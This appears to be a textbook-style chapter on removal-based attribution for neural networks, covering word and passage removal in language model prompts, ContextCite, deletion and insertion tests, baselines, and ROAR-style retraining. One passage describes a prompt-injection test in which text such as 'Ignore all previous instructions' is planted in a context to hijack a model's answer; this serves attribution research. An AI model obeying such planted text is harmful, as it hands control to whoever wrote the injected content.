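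Checking that the adaptation leaves outputs on complete inputs unchanged is useful but not sufficient, because the adapted network can still behave differently when inputs are missing. We can see this with the earlier network f = x1 and data that contain only (1, 1) and (−1, −1), using 0 to mark a missing input. If we train a copy of the network on masked inputs, it learns to return x2 when x1 is missing, because the two are always equal. Both networks return the same output on every complete input. But when we remove x1 from (1, 1), the original's output falls from 1 to 0, while the copy's stays at 1. Leave-one-out therefore gives x1 a score of 1 in the original and 0 in the copy.

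Token dropping and layer masking avoid this problem because they use only the original weights, so the network doesn't learn new ways to compensate for a missing input. They are better understood as removal rules than as new networks, and like any other removal rule, they can be good or bad choices.

MCal falls in between, and its inability to restore lost evidence is an advantage here. In the example, the original network returns 0 whenever x1 is missing, whether x2 is 1 or −1. A correction that receives only this output can't use x2, so it can't make the original network appear to have an ability it lacks. To keep the clean outputs intact, a researcher should apply MCal only to masked inputs. Even a correction fitted at a masking rate of zero would change the clean outputs, because making each clean prediction more confident keeps lowering the loss.

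The right way to handle missing inputs depends on which network someone has to explain. A bank that is choosing a model for next year can train it on loan applications with some inputs masked and explain that model directly. If the bank has to explain a loan it refused last year, it needs the network that made the decision, with its weights unchanged. Explaining a retrained copy could show which information would have supported the refusal, but not which information the original network used.

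## Removing words and passages from a language model's input

Text is easier to shorten than a photograph or a table row because language models accept inputs of many lengths. If we delete a word, the model can run on the remaining words without a replacement for the deleted one. But deletion can break the grammar or reverse the meaning, so researchers have tried several other methods.

### Removing a single word

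Suppose a classifier labels the film review "The plot is hardly original" as negative, and we want to know how much "hardly" contributed. If each word is one token, "original" is in position 5. The table shows five ways to remove "hardly".

| Method | What the classifier receives | Position of "original" | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The plot is original | 4 | text input |
| Mask symbol or placeholder | The plot is ___ original | 5 | text input |
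| Zero embedding | five tokens, with zeros for the fourth | 5 | the model's internals |
| Blocked attention | five tokens, but the others get no information from the fourth | 5 | the model's internals |
| Averaging over substitutes | The plot is very original, The plot is not original, and so on | 5 | text input, and a second model to suggest words |

All five methods also need the classifier's output probabilities.

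Deleting "hardly" from the review sentence "The plot is hardly original" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "original" leaves the fragment "The plot is hardly". A placeholder shows where a word is missing, but the result isn't ordinary English either. Substituting another word usually preserves the grammar but adds content that the reviewer didn't write.

BERT has a separate code for each position, so deleting text gives every later token a new code. Llama and many other recent models instead encode the distances between tokens, so deletion changes only the distances between tokens before the deleted text and tokens after it.

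An *embedding* is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Setting it to all zeros doesn't make the token blank, because BERT still adds the position code to it. In this literature, "zero" can mean either a list of zeros or entry number zero in the vocabulary, which in BERT is a padding symbol with its own embedding.

### Averaging over likely substitutes

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, applied conditional removal to text. They hide one word, use BERT to estimate how likely each word in its vocabulary is to fill the gap, and average the classifier's output over these candidates:

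p(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ p(y | w, x₋ᵢ) × p(w | x₋ᵢ)

Here y is the class, x₋ᵢ is the sentence without word i, and the sum runs over the candidates w. The vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so the method skips candidates with a probability below 0.00001 and rescales the rest. A word's score is the resulting drop in the log odds of the class, log₂[p / (1 − p)].

In one example, a classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with the padding symbol reduced the probability to 0.890, so the comma got a score of 2.5. Averaging limits the influence of unlikely replacements. The word "not" in place of the comma would reduce the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" only a 0.2% chance of appearing there, so this replacement lowers the average by about 0.001.

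Across 500 explanations, words that people had tagged as neutral got a mean score of 0.053 with averaging and 0.175 with padding. This is good evidence for averaging if the classifiers respond to words roughly as people do, but the classifiers' accuracy on film reviews was only 73% to 86%.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring words in 700 reviews and measured the area under the curve of the falling probability, where a smaller area is better. The area was 0.497 for averaging, 0.517 for a symbol for unknown words, and 0.528 for padding. The differences are small, and the test favoured averaging because the test, like averaging, filled the gaps with words drawn from BERT.

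Substitutes can restore what we wanted to remove, just as an inpainter can redraw a dog's nose. Suppose the classifier gives our review a 95% chance of being negative with "hardly" or "not" in the gap, and 10% with "very" or no word. If BERT gives "hardly", "not" and similar words a total probability of 80%, and "very" and similar words 20%, the average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%. Replacing "hardly" with BERT's substitutes therefore lowers the prediction by 17 points, while deleting it lowers the prediction by 85. The 17-point drop is what to expect if the word is illegible, and the 85-point drop is what to expect if the review never contained it.

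### Which method disturbs the classifier least?

Hase and colleagues compared all five methods, using the mask symbol as the placeholder. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on two of their six datasets, the SNLI sentence pairs and the SST-2 film reviews. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. They removed the same tokens with every method, so differences in accuracy must come from the methods.

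Blocked attention and the mask symbol did best. The table shows the largest lead the better of the two had over the third-best method.

| Model | SNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.61 points | 2.42 points |
| RoBERTa | 5.48 points | 4.72 points |

With BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero embeddings than with the mask symbol. With RoBERTa on the same dataset, it was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention. Averaging over substitutes regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend blocked attention or the mask symbol for classifiers without Counterfactual Training, and consider deletion acceptable as well for classifiers with it.

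Kim and colleagues had not tested the mask symbol because it never appears when classifiers are trained on their task. But it appears constantly in the earlier, general training of BERT and RoBERTa, which probably explains why it worked well.

The poor result for averaging is more surprising, because exact conditional removal from an ideal classifier gives the best possible predictions from the remaining words. Averaging probably does poorly because BERT can't produce good substitutes when most of a sentence is missing. For this reason, Kim and colleagues replaced at most 20% of the words in their own test. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against averaging when only one word is missing.

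*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows that deleting words and blocking attention to them differ only in that deletion shifts the positions of later words, so RoBERTa's loss of up to 4.72 points must come from that shift. After deletion, words that were far apart become neighbours, and the model may process them as a phrase.

The comparison dates from 2021 and covers only encoder models that classify short texts. Most current chat models generate text from left to right and weren't trained with a mask symbol, so one of the two recommended methods can't be used on them. Newer work mostly removes whole sentences or documents from a prompt.

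### Removing a passage from a prompt

People often give a language model several documents and ask a question about them. To find out which passage an answer came from, we can remove one and run the model again. The output is now a piece of text rather than a class, so we need a number to compare. The usual choice is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer:

ln p(R | C, Q) − ln p(R | C without s, Q)

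Here C is the context, Q is the question, s is the removed passage, and R is the model's answer with the full context. The probability of R is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. For example, a three-token answer with token probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. If removing a passage lowers the last token's probability to 0.05, the answer's probability becomes 0.036, and the drop in log-probability is ln 10, or about 2.3.

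Removing text from the input measures what caused an answer, which may differ from what supports it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls identifying the cause *contributive* attribution and identifying the support *corroborative* attribution. If a model misinterprets a sentence and states something false, the sentence caused the statement but doesn't support it.

The same formula works for a single statement in a longer answer, with the earlier part of the answer left in the input. But that earlier text can repeat the removed information. If an answer begins "The coating turns blue" and continues "The blue warns engineers", the model can copy the second "blue" from the first. Removing the source passage may then have little effect on the second statement.

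### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, usually needs fewer runs than leave-one-out:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Create a random prompt by keeping or deleting each source with equal probability.
3. Compute the probability p of the original answer given this prompt, and convert it to log odds, ln[p / (1 − p)].
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 32 times.
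5. Fit a Lasso that predicts the log odds from which sources were present. Its weights are the scores.

The method resembles LIME, but it doesn't give more weight to prompts that are closer to the original. It can use fewer runs than there are sources because most answers depend on only a few sentences, and a Lasso sets most sources' weights to zero. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The answer depended mainly on two sentences, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model fitted well.

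Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Two contained questions about Wikipedia articles or several documents, and the third contained news articles to summarize. They measured how much the log-probability dropped after removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores ranked the effects of new random deletions.

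With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out and scores based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. No method can beat leave-one-out at finding the source whose removal causes the largest drop, because that drop is the leave-one-out score. ContextCite's advantage for that task is that it needs less computation.

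Both measures use the same kind of deletion as the method, so a test with planted instructions is a more independent check. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted text such as "Ignore all previous instructions" into the context to take control of the model's response. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. But such a command has an unusually strong effect on the response, so it is easier to find than the evidence for an ordinary answer.

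### When two passages state the same fact

Suppose passages A and B both say that a museum opened in 1931, and we ask the model when the museum opened. The table gives made-up but plausible probabilities for the answer "1931". The last column is the best linear fit to the log odds, without the Lasso's penalty.

| Passages kept | Probability of "1931" | Log odds | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.90 | 2.20 | 3.90 |
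| A only | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.50 |
| B only | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.50 |
| neither | 0.01 | −4.60 | −2.90 |

Removing both passages reduces the probability from 90% to 1%, but removing either one alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each a score of zero. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the model had ignored the passages. The unit min(1, x1 + x2) in the first section behaved the same way.

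The linear fit gives each passage a weight of 3.40, so it detects that they matter. But it predicts that removing one passage will reduce the probability from 98% to 62%, when the probability doesn't change. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method, criticizes ContextCite for this sensitivity to redundancy.

The problem gets worse with more copies. A copy makes a difference only when all the others are missing, and each extra copy halves the chance of that in a random prompt. ContextCite therefore gives each supporting passage less credit when more passages support the answer. Each copy's weight falls to 0.42 with five copies and to about 0.01 with ten. The Shapley value, computed from the same log odds, divides the total difference of 6.79 equally, so each of ten copies gets 0.68.

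A score of zero can also mean that the model learned the answer in training and didn't need the passages. We can tell the two cases apart by removing all the passages at once. If the answer's probability stays high, the model didn't need them. If it falls, some of the passages probably duplicate each other, and we should treat those that state the same fact as one source.

### Estimating every leave-one-out score

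Liaw and colleagues estimate all the leave-one-out values without running the model once per passage. They give each passage i a number wᵢ, where 0 means fully present and 1 means removed, and multiply other tokens' attention to it by 1 − wᵢ before rescaling. This makes the log-probability of the answer a smooth function φ(w), so they can use a Taylor series to estimate its value at wᵢ = 1 from its derivatives at w = 0.

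One backward pass through the model gives the first derivative for every passage. These derivatives alone can be badly wrong about the effect of removing a passage if that effect isn't linear, so the algorithm also computes how they change along random directions. It discards the extreme results and averages the rest to estimate the higher-order terms for all passages at once. It then removes the passages with the largest estimated errors one at a time to compute their values exactly.

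The guarantee depends on an assumption called *stability*:

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0 and r ≥ 1

T⁽ʳ⁾ contains the coefficients of degree r in the Taylor series, and ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Informally, interactions among many passages must shrink quickly as the degree rises. The proof uses B = 4. If α(4) is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimate is within ε × α(4) of the true value, and the number of evaluations is at most of the order

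min{ n, [ √log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) ] / ε }

where n is the number of passages. For a long enough prompt, the number of evaluations doesn't depend on n at all. Liaw and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed chance of failure, no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

The constants in the proof are large, though. With ε = 1/16 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee requires about 19,500 evaluations, so it saves work only if the prompt has more pieces than that. Each evaluation also takes longer than an ordinary run because it computes several derivatives. The guarantee also permits a large error if α(4) is large.

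In practice, far fewer evaluations may be enough. Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using one prompt with 12 short news items, only one of which contained the answer. They evaluated that item exactly and estimated the rest from eight random directions, repeating the experiment 128 times. The estimates varied less than those from an earlier technique that used the same number of directions. The size of the coefficients fell over the first four degrees, which is consistent with stability but doesn't establish it for other prompts.

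Liaw and colleagues call these experiments "extremely minimal" and note that removing each of the 12 items in turn may be faster. Even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out would give both passages about the museum a score of zero.

### Words and sentences give different levels of agreement

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked whether removal scores from an open model can explain a closed one. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage. For each model, they deleted one piece of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in the log odds of "yes" against "no". They measured agreement between two models with r², the share of the variation in one model's scores that can be predicted linearly from the other's.

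| Deleted piece | Median agreement on predictions | Median agreement on removal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Word | 0.719 | 0.168 |

The sentence scores cover 27,516 deletions, and the word scores cover a random sample of 10,000. Agreement was still 0.175 after shuffling the scores in the BoolQ data, and it was at least 0.913 between repeated measurements. If shuffling gives a similar figure for words, models agree on individual words no more than they would by chance.

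The drop from sentences to words has at least two possible explanations. Deleting a single word usually has a small effect, so a little noise can hide any agreement. It also often leaves the sentence ungrammatical, and models may respond differently to such sentences, as we would expect from Hase and colleagues' argument about unfamiliar inputs. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, but researchers could do so by comparing word deletions that leave the sentence grammatical with deletions that don't, matched by the size of their effect.

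Part of the agreement on predictions comes from models giving the same answers. Among questions whose correct answer is "yes", the median agreement was 0.498 on predictions and 0.428 on sentence scores. For "no" questions, the medians were 0.407 and 0.429. The gap between agreement on predictions and agreement on sentence scores is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

An open model can still sometimes show which sentence matters most to a closed one. In the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, the most influential sentence was the same for Qwen and GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. In the other two-thirds, it was the same 47% of the time. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because these don't give users log-probabilities.

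### When a shortened prompt is an ordinary input

Removing a whole document from a prompt often leaves an ordinary input, since a prompt with four documents is as normal as one with five. This is the main advantage of removing passages over greying out patches of a photograph. But the rest of the prompt has to make sense without the passage. If the documents are numbered, deleting one can leave a list that skips from 2 to 4. If one sentence introduces Marie Curie and the next begins with "She", deleting the first leaves it unclear who "She" is.

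The question can also depend on the removed passage. If we ask "What does the letter say about the rent?" and remove the letter, a good model will respond that there is no letter. The probability of the original answer falls sharply, but the same would happen with any other question about the letter. To measure the effect of the sentence about rent, we should remove only that sentence or substitute a letter that doesn't mention rent. Hase and colleagues never removed words from the question in datasets that pair a question with a document, because the question determines how the model should process the document. Chlenski and colleagues deleted sentences from the whole prompt, but restricting the deletions to the passage changed the agreement between models by less than 0.05.

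Another difficulty is that the formula keeps scoring the original answer even if the model would no longer give it. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.6 with the full context, 0.001 without passage A, and 0.0001 without passage B. Its log probability drops by 6.4 when A is removed and by 8.7 when B is removed, which makes B look clearly more important even though the model would almost always give a different answer in both cases. The difference between the scores comes from two very small probabilities, which training may have done little to determine.

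Removing a passage can also make the original answer much less likely when the model only words the same fact differently. For example, a model that first answered "It turns blue" may now answer "Blue". Small changes add up over a long answer. If each of 100 tokens becomes 2% less likely, the answer's log-probability (natural log) falls by about 2.0, as much as when one crucial word falls from 90% to 12%.

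We can reduce these problems by scoring only the words that carry the fact, such as "blue", and by letting the model write a new answer after each important removal. If the new answer states the same fact, the model didn't need the passage for it, even if the log-probability fell a lot. If the model instead answers that the documents don't contain the information, the passage was necessary, and the exact size of the drop matters little.

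## Testing an explanation by deleting the inputs it marks

An explanation of a network's output is hard to check because nobody knows which features really mattered. Researchers therefore often test an explanation by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes. But the test also runs the network on partial inputs, so it needs its own rule for removing features, and the choice of rule can determine which explanation scores best.

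### Four common scores

Suppose an explanation has ranked the n features of an input. The *deletion* test removes them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the output after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is the average output:

deletion = (1/n) × Σ v(all features except the top k), summed over k = 1 to n

A low score is good, because removing important features should make the output fall quickly. *Insertion* starts with every feature absent and restores them in the same order, so a high score is good:

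insertion = (1/n) × Σ v(only the top k features), summed over k = 1 to n

With photographs, programs usually remove or restore pixels in batches.

Some explanations only mark a set of features R, such as one sentence of a review. DeYoung and co-workers introduced two scores for these in 2020:

sufficiency = v(N) − v(R)

comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without R)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 90% chance of being negative. It gives 80% when it receives only the marked sentence and 30% when it receives the rest of the review without that sentence. Sufficiency is the first drop, 10 points, and comprehensiveness is the second, 60 points. A lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name, because it means the marked sentence preserves the prediction. If an explanation scores every word instead of marking a set, researchers can mark the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average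 the results.

One of these scores can be the best possible while the other is the worst possible. For example, an explanation might mark only x1 for each of the two units from the first section, at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of 0. For max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 1, which is the best value for comprehensiveness and the worst for sufficiency. For min(1, x1 + x2), both are 0, which is the worst value for comprehensiveness and the best for sufficiency. The scores differ in this way because the first unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are present, while the second outputs 1 when either is present.

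### When the explanation and its test share a removal rule

All four scores depend on v, so they depend on the removal rule. For example, a network that computes f = 3·x1 + x2 outputs 8 at the input (1, 5). One explanation ranks x1 first because it has the larger weight. Input×Gradient multiplies each weight by its input, which gives 3 and 5, so it ranks x2 first.

| Baseline | Drop from removing x1 | Drop from removing x2 | Deletion score, x1 first | Deletion score, x2 first |
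|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| (−1, 4) | 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |

With a baseline of (0, 0), removing x2 first lowers the output from 8 to 3 and then to 0, so Input×Gradient scores better. With a baseline of (−1, 4), removing x1 first lowers it from 8 to 2 and then to 1, so the ranking by weight scores better. Both results are correct, but they compare the input with different alternatives.

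In a linear network, replacing feature i's value xᵢ with its baseline value bᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. This drop is also the feature's leave-one-out score for that baseline. Removing the features with the largest drops first gives the lowest (best) possible deletion score, so leave-one-out always achieves it when the deletion test uses the same baseline, even if that baseline is a poor choice.

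For linear networks, *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which averages a network's outputs over random masks, get the best deletion scores when the deletion test uses a zero baseline. This is correct if those methods also use a zero baseline.

Their other result concerns a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each "removed" feature. They conclude that ranking features by weight is best under this test, but it is the worst. The noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, so it raises the output by half the feature's weight. In our example, disturbing x1 first gives average outputs of 9.5 and then 10, while disturbing x2 first gives 8.5 and then 10. A lower score is better, and starting with the smallest weight gives the lower score. The best ranking still changes with the removal rule,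 so their broader point holds.

In a deeper network, using the same removal rule for the explanation and the test can also hide a fault. Suppose a black square over a patch of empty sky makes a classifier change its answer from "dog" to "crossword puzzle". Occlusion with black squares gives that patch a high score. A deletion test with black squares then removes the patch first, the probability of "dog" drops sharply, and the explanation gets an excellent score because the test repeats its mistake.

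Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train an explanation method on the test itself. Their network, Ra-NEM, learns to rank pixels so that a classifier's output stays high when only the top-ranked ones remain. During training, they fill the hidden pixels with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or random noise. For evaluation, they use zeros for deletion and blur for insertion, as is common.

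Across four classifiers and 1,000 photographs, Ra-NEM's insertion score exceeded its deletion score by an average of 0.494. The difference was 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on the other.

Ra-NEM was tested on new photographs, but with fills that had been used in its training. When Møller and colleagues repeated the test on one classifier with each of the three fills, the three methods kept their order, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrank from 0.20 with zeros to 0.06 with blur. A fill not used in training would be a fairer check. Training a method to do well on these curves is reasonable if good curves are the goal, but the curves are then weak evidence that its rankings are right.

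### Changing the baseline changes the winner

Picard and colleagues tested how much the baseline matters, using more than 15 attribution methods and 11 baselines, including single colours, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. They ran all 11 baselines on a ResNet-50 and nine of them on a vision transformer, producing over 20,000 explanations. On both networks, the deletion ranking of the methods changed a great deal from one baseline to another. The insertion ranking was much steadier than the deletion ranking on the ResNet-50, but only slightly steadier on the transformer.

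A consistent ranking can still be wrong. At each step, Picard and colleagues measured the distance between the network's activations for the altered image and those for the nearest training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out-of-distribution, while most of the deletion score came from images that were not. They conclude that insertion mainly reflects how the network handles out-of-distribution images. The insertion test starts with an image made entirely of baseline pixels, and the method whose pixels soonest bring the network's activations closer to those for training images scores best.

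The difference partly follows from the shapes of the curves. In a deletion test, the output is high only at the start, when most of the photograph is still there. In an insertion test, a good ranking of the inputs makes the output rise early and stay high, even while much of the image is missing. But methods are ranked by the gaps between their curves, and the share of the area doesn't show where those gaps arise. Most of the area under the deletion curves could come from ordinary images even if the gaps between methods come mainly from strange ones.

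Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information and keeps images close to the training data, but none of the existing baselines they tried did both well. The baselines that lowered the network's raw class scores most also moved the images furthest from the training data. ResNet-50 classified most images that contained only baseline pixels with high confidence.

A generator that fills in the deleted inputs can redraw what the test removed, as the inpainters described earlier did. Picard and colleagues show a case where a generator filled in two quite different masks, one of them random, and produced nearly the same image both times. The explanations that correspond to these masks would therefore get similar deletion scores.

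Their own solution is a baseline image tailored to each network. They start with the average strength of each spatial frequency in the dataset, which fixes how much coarse and fine detail the image contains. They then adjust only the phases, the positions of the light and dark waves that make up the image, to minimize

‖ h(image) ‖²

where h gives the network's activations just before its last layer. When these are zero, the last layer receives no evidence for any class and outputs only its built-in constants.

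This baseline balanced the two aims better than the others did. However, both measures depend on the network's final activations, which the procedure had pushed towards zero, so some improvement was likely. An image that is neutral as a whole may also stop being neutral when half of it covers a photograph. Picard and colleagues don't show that using the new baseline ranks explanations more accurately, which would require a case where the correct ranking is known.

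Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) had proposed a simpler remedy, subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. They compared six attribution methods and reported that the combined score made the rankings more consistent across baselines. Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 methods and 10 baselines, and the ranking still depended on the baseline. They attribute the different result to the baselines used in the earlier study, none of which removed much information.

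The linear example supports their doubts. In it, an ordering's combined score equals the drop from removing the feature it puts first. With a baseline of (0, 0), the score is 3 if x1 comes first and 5 if x2 does. With a baseline of (−1, 4), the scores are 6 and 1, so the winner changes, as it did before. Subtraction does cancel harm that depends only on how many pixels the test hides, but such harm shifts every method's score by the same amount, so it couldn't have changed the ranking.

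### A random ranking as a control

Including a random ranking in a deletion test shows whether the test can distinguish good explanations from bad ones, as in Jain and colleagues' top-k test. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, included one when testing explanations of a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained the model on 792 scans and tested the explanations on 116 others, removing patches in four ways. Two replaced patches with black or white values far outside the range of real scans, one used the lowest intensity in the scan, and the fourth was attention masking.

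The table gives deletion scores (lower is better) for a random ranking and four of the explanation methods. All four use gradients for a particular class.

| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
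| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best method beat the random ranking by only 0.009, and their 95% intervals overlapped. With attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore the patches, the lead was 0.176. Someone who used only black patches might have concluded that none of these explanations was any good, even though the same explanations did well with masking.

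In the results from Poolpol and colleagues, the replacement strategy has a large and reliable effect on how well the test separates the top two methods from chance. Their figures don't support their broader claim that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the strategy, because the same two methods always lead and, although these swap places, their intervals overlap in every column. The network was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the results may differ for a more accurate network.

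The study also shows why a comparison should only include explanations of the same thing. Grad-CAM explains one chosen class, while some attention maps show where a transformer gathers information without referring to any class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 of a plain attention map. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage had come from using the class.

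### Remove and retrain

Another way to stop masked images from disturbing the network is to train a new network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, built a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) on this idea:

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the dataset's mean colour.
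3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Train four more networks in the same way and average the results.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

A better explanation should make accuracy fall faster as the inputs it marks are deleted. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on ImageNet and on sets of food and bird photographs. They included a random ranking and a simple edge detector as controls, since neither depends on the network.

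The random ranking shows how much retraining matters. ResNet-50 was 76.68% accurate on complete ImageNet photographs. Deleting 90% of the pixels at random reduced the original network's accuracy to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. So most of the drop occurred because the original network couldn't handle such images, not because information was lost.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 noisy gradient maps, did far better. The original SmoothGrad, which averages noisy maps without squaring them first, did worse than a single map.

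### What retraining measures

The retrained network isn't the one the explanation describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this objection but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

An experiment on synthetic data shows how removing features can give different results with and without retraining the model. Each example has 16 features, and its label is the sign of a hidden number z. Only four features contain z, but all 16 contain a shared noise term about ten times as strong. The features were removed in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that lack z. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 of those features, 75% of the total, were gone.

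Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR. But the 12 features were useful to the original model because they contain the shared noise, which a linear model can subtract from the other four to expose z. It is therefore reasonable for the original model to fail when the 12 are removed, although a retrained model can learn to cancel the noise using the remaining four. ROAR correctly shows that the data contain enough information without the 12 features, but it doesn't show that the original model ignored them.

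Redundant features cause a similar problem. If two columns are identical and the original network uses only the first, a retrained network can switch to the second, as the network trained on masked inputs did in an earlier example. Deleting the first column would then not lower accuracy, so the test would give no credit to an explanation that correctly ranked that column highest. Hooker and colleagues recommend deleting increasing shares of the features and looking for a sudden fall in accuracy when the last copy is deleted. This can show that the copies matter as a group, but not which one the original network used.

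The position of the mask can also reveal the correct label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which a network must say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so ROAR covers it with a flat colour. The retrained network can then learn to answer "left" when the covered area is on the left. Its accuracy stays high even though every object is hidden, so the good explanation gets a very poor score.

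Rong and colleagues separate the sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, and let I stand for *mutual information*, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the altered image provides beyond what the mask provides, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third is the information about the class that the mask would add once the altered image is known. If the fill is a recognizable colour, anyone can work out the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

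When the two classes in the left-or-right task are equally common, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits. The altered image therefore contains one bit of information about the class, which is enough for perfect accuracy, and all of it comes from the hole.

### Repairs to the test: ROAD, GOAR and EVAL-X

Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD (remove and debias), is designed to make the mask hard to detect. It fills the gaps with *noisy linear imputation*, which estimates missing pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise. They report that the ranking of explanations then depends less on whether the test removes the most or least important pixels first. They also found that skipping the retraining reduced computation by up to 99% and made no significant difference to the results.

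Skipping the retraining has the advantage of testing the original network. That network also hasn't been trained on inputs where a hole on the left meant the answer was "left", although it may still respond to the outline of a mask. Whether the fill disturbs a particular network needs to be checked separately each time.

Smooth fills may also favour some explanations. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are biased towards blurry attributions. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar, so most of the information in scattered deleted pixels can be recovered from the pixels around them. A blurry explanation marks a whole area, and deleting it removes the neighbours too. Without retraining, the bias can go the other way. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), a network's output fell partly because information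 was lost and partly because the masked pixels were isolated, so a scattered explanation can score better because of the disturbance it causes.

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) addresses another arbitrary choice, the coordinates used to describe the input. A photograph can be described as a list of pixel values or a list of frequencies, and deleting the top 10% of one list is not the same as deleting the top 10% of the other. GOAR is designed to give results that don't depend on this choice, and it projects altered inputs back towards the data. The study compared seven attribution methods and a random control on small images, tables and synthetic data. The paper reports that only GOAR assessed the explanations accurately where the important features were known in advance. Data with known important features are the right kind for this test, but they are much simpler than ImageNet.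 Like ROAR, GOAR also retrains, so it measures what a new network can learn.

A more direct way to stop the leak is to choose the training masks without using the image. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) does this in a test that deletes patches independently of the image, its class and the explanation. The mask then contains no information about the class (I(M; C) = 0). The network trains on the same kind of deletion that the test uses.

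EVAL-X (Jethani et al., 2021) trains a separate evaluator network to predict the label from randomly masked inputs, then scores an explanation by how well the evaluator predicts the label from the features the explanation selects. Suppose an explanation method encodes the label in its selections, choosing one blank pixel in the top left corner for every cat and one in the top right for every dog. A network retrained on those selections would learn the code and classify every image correctly. The evaluator would do no better than guessing, because the random masks it was trained on reveal each corner equally often for cats and dogs.

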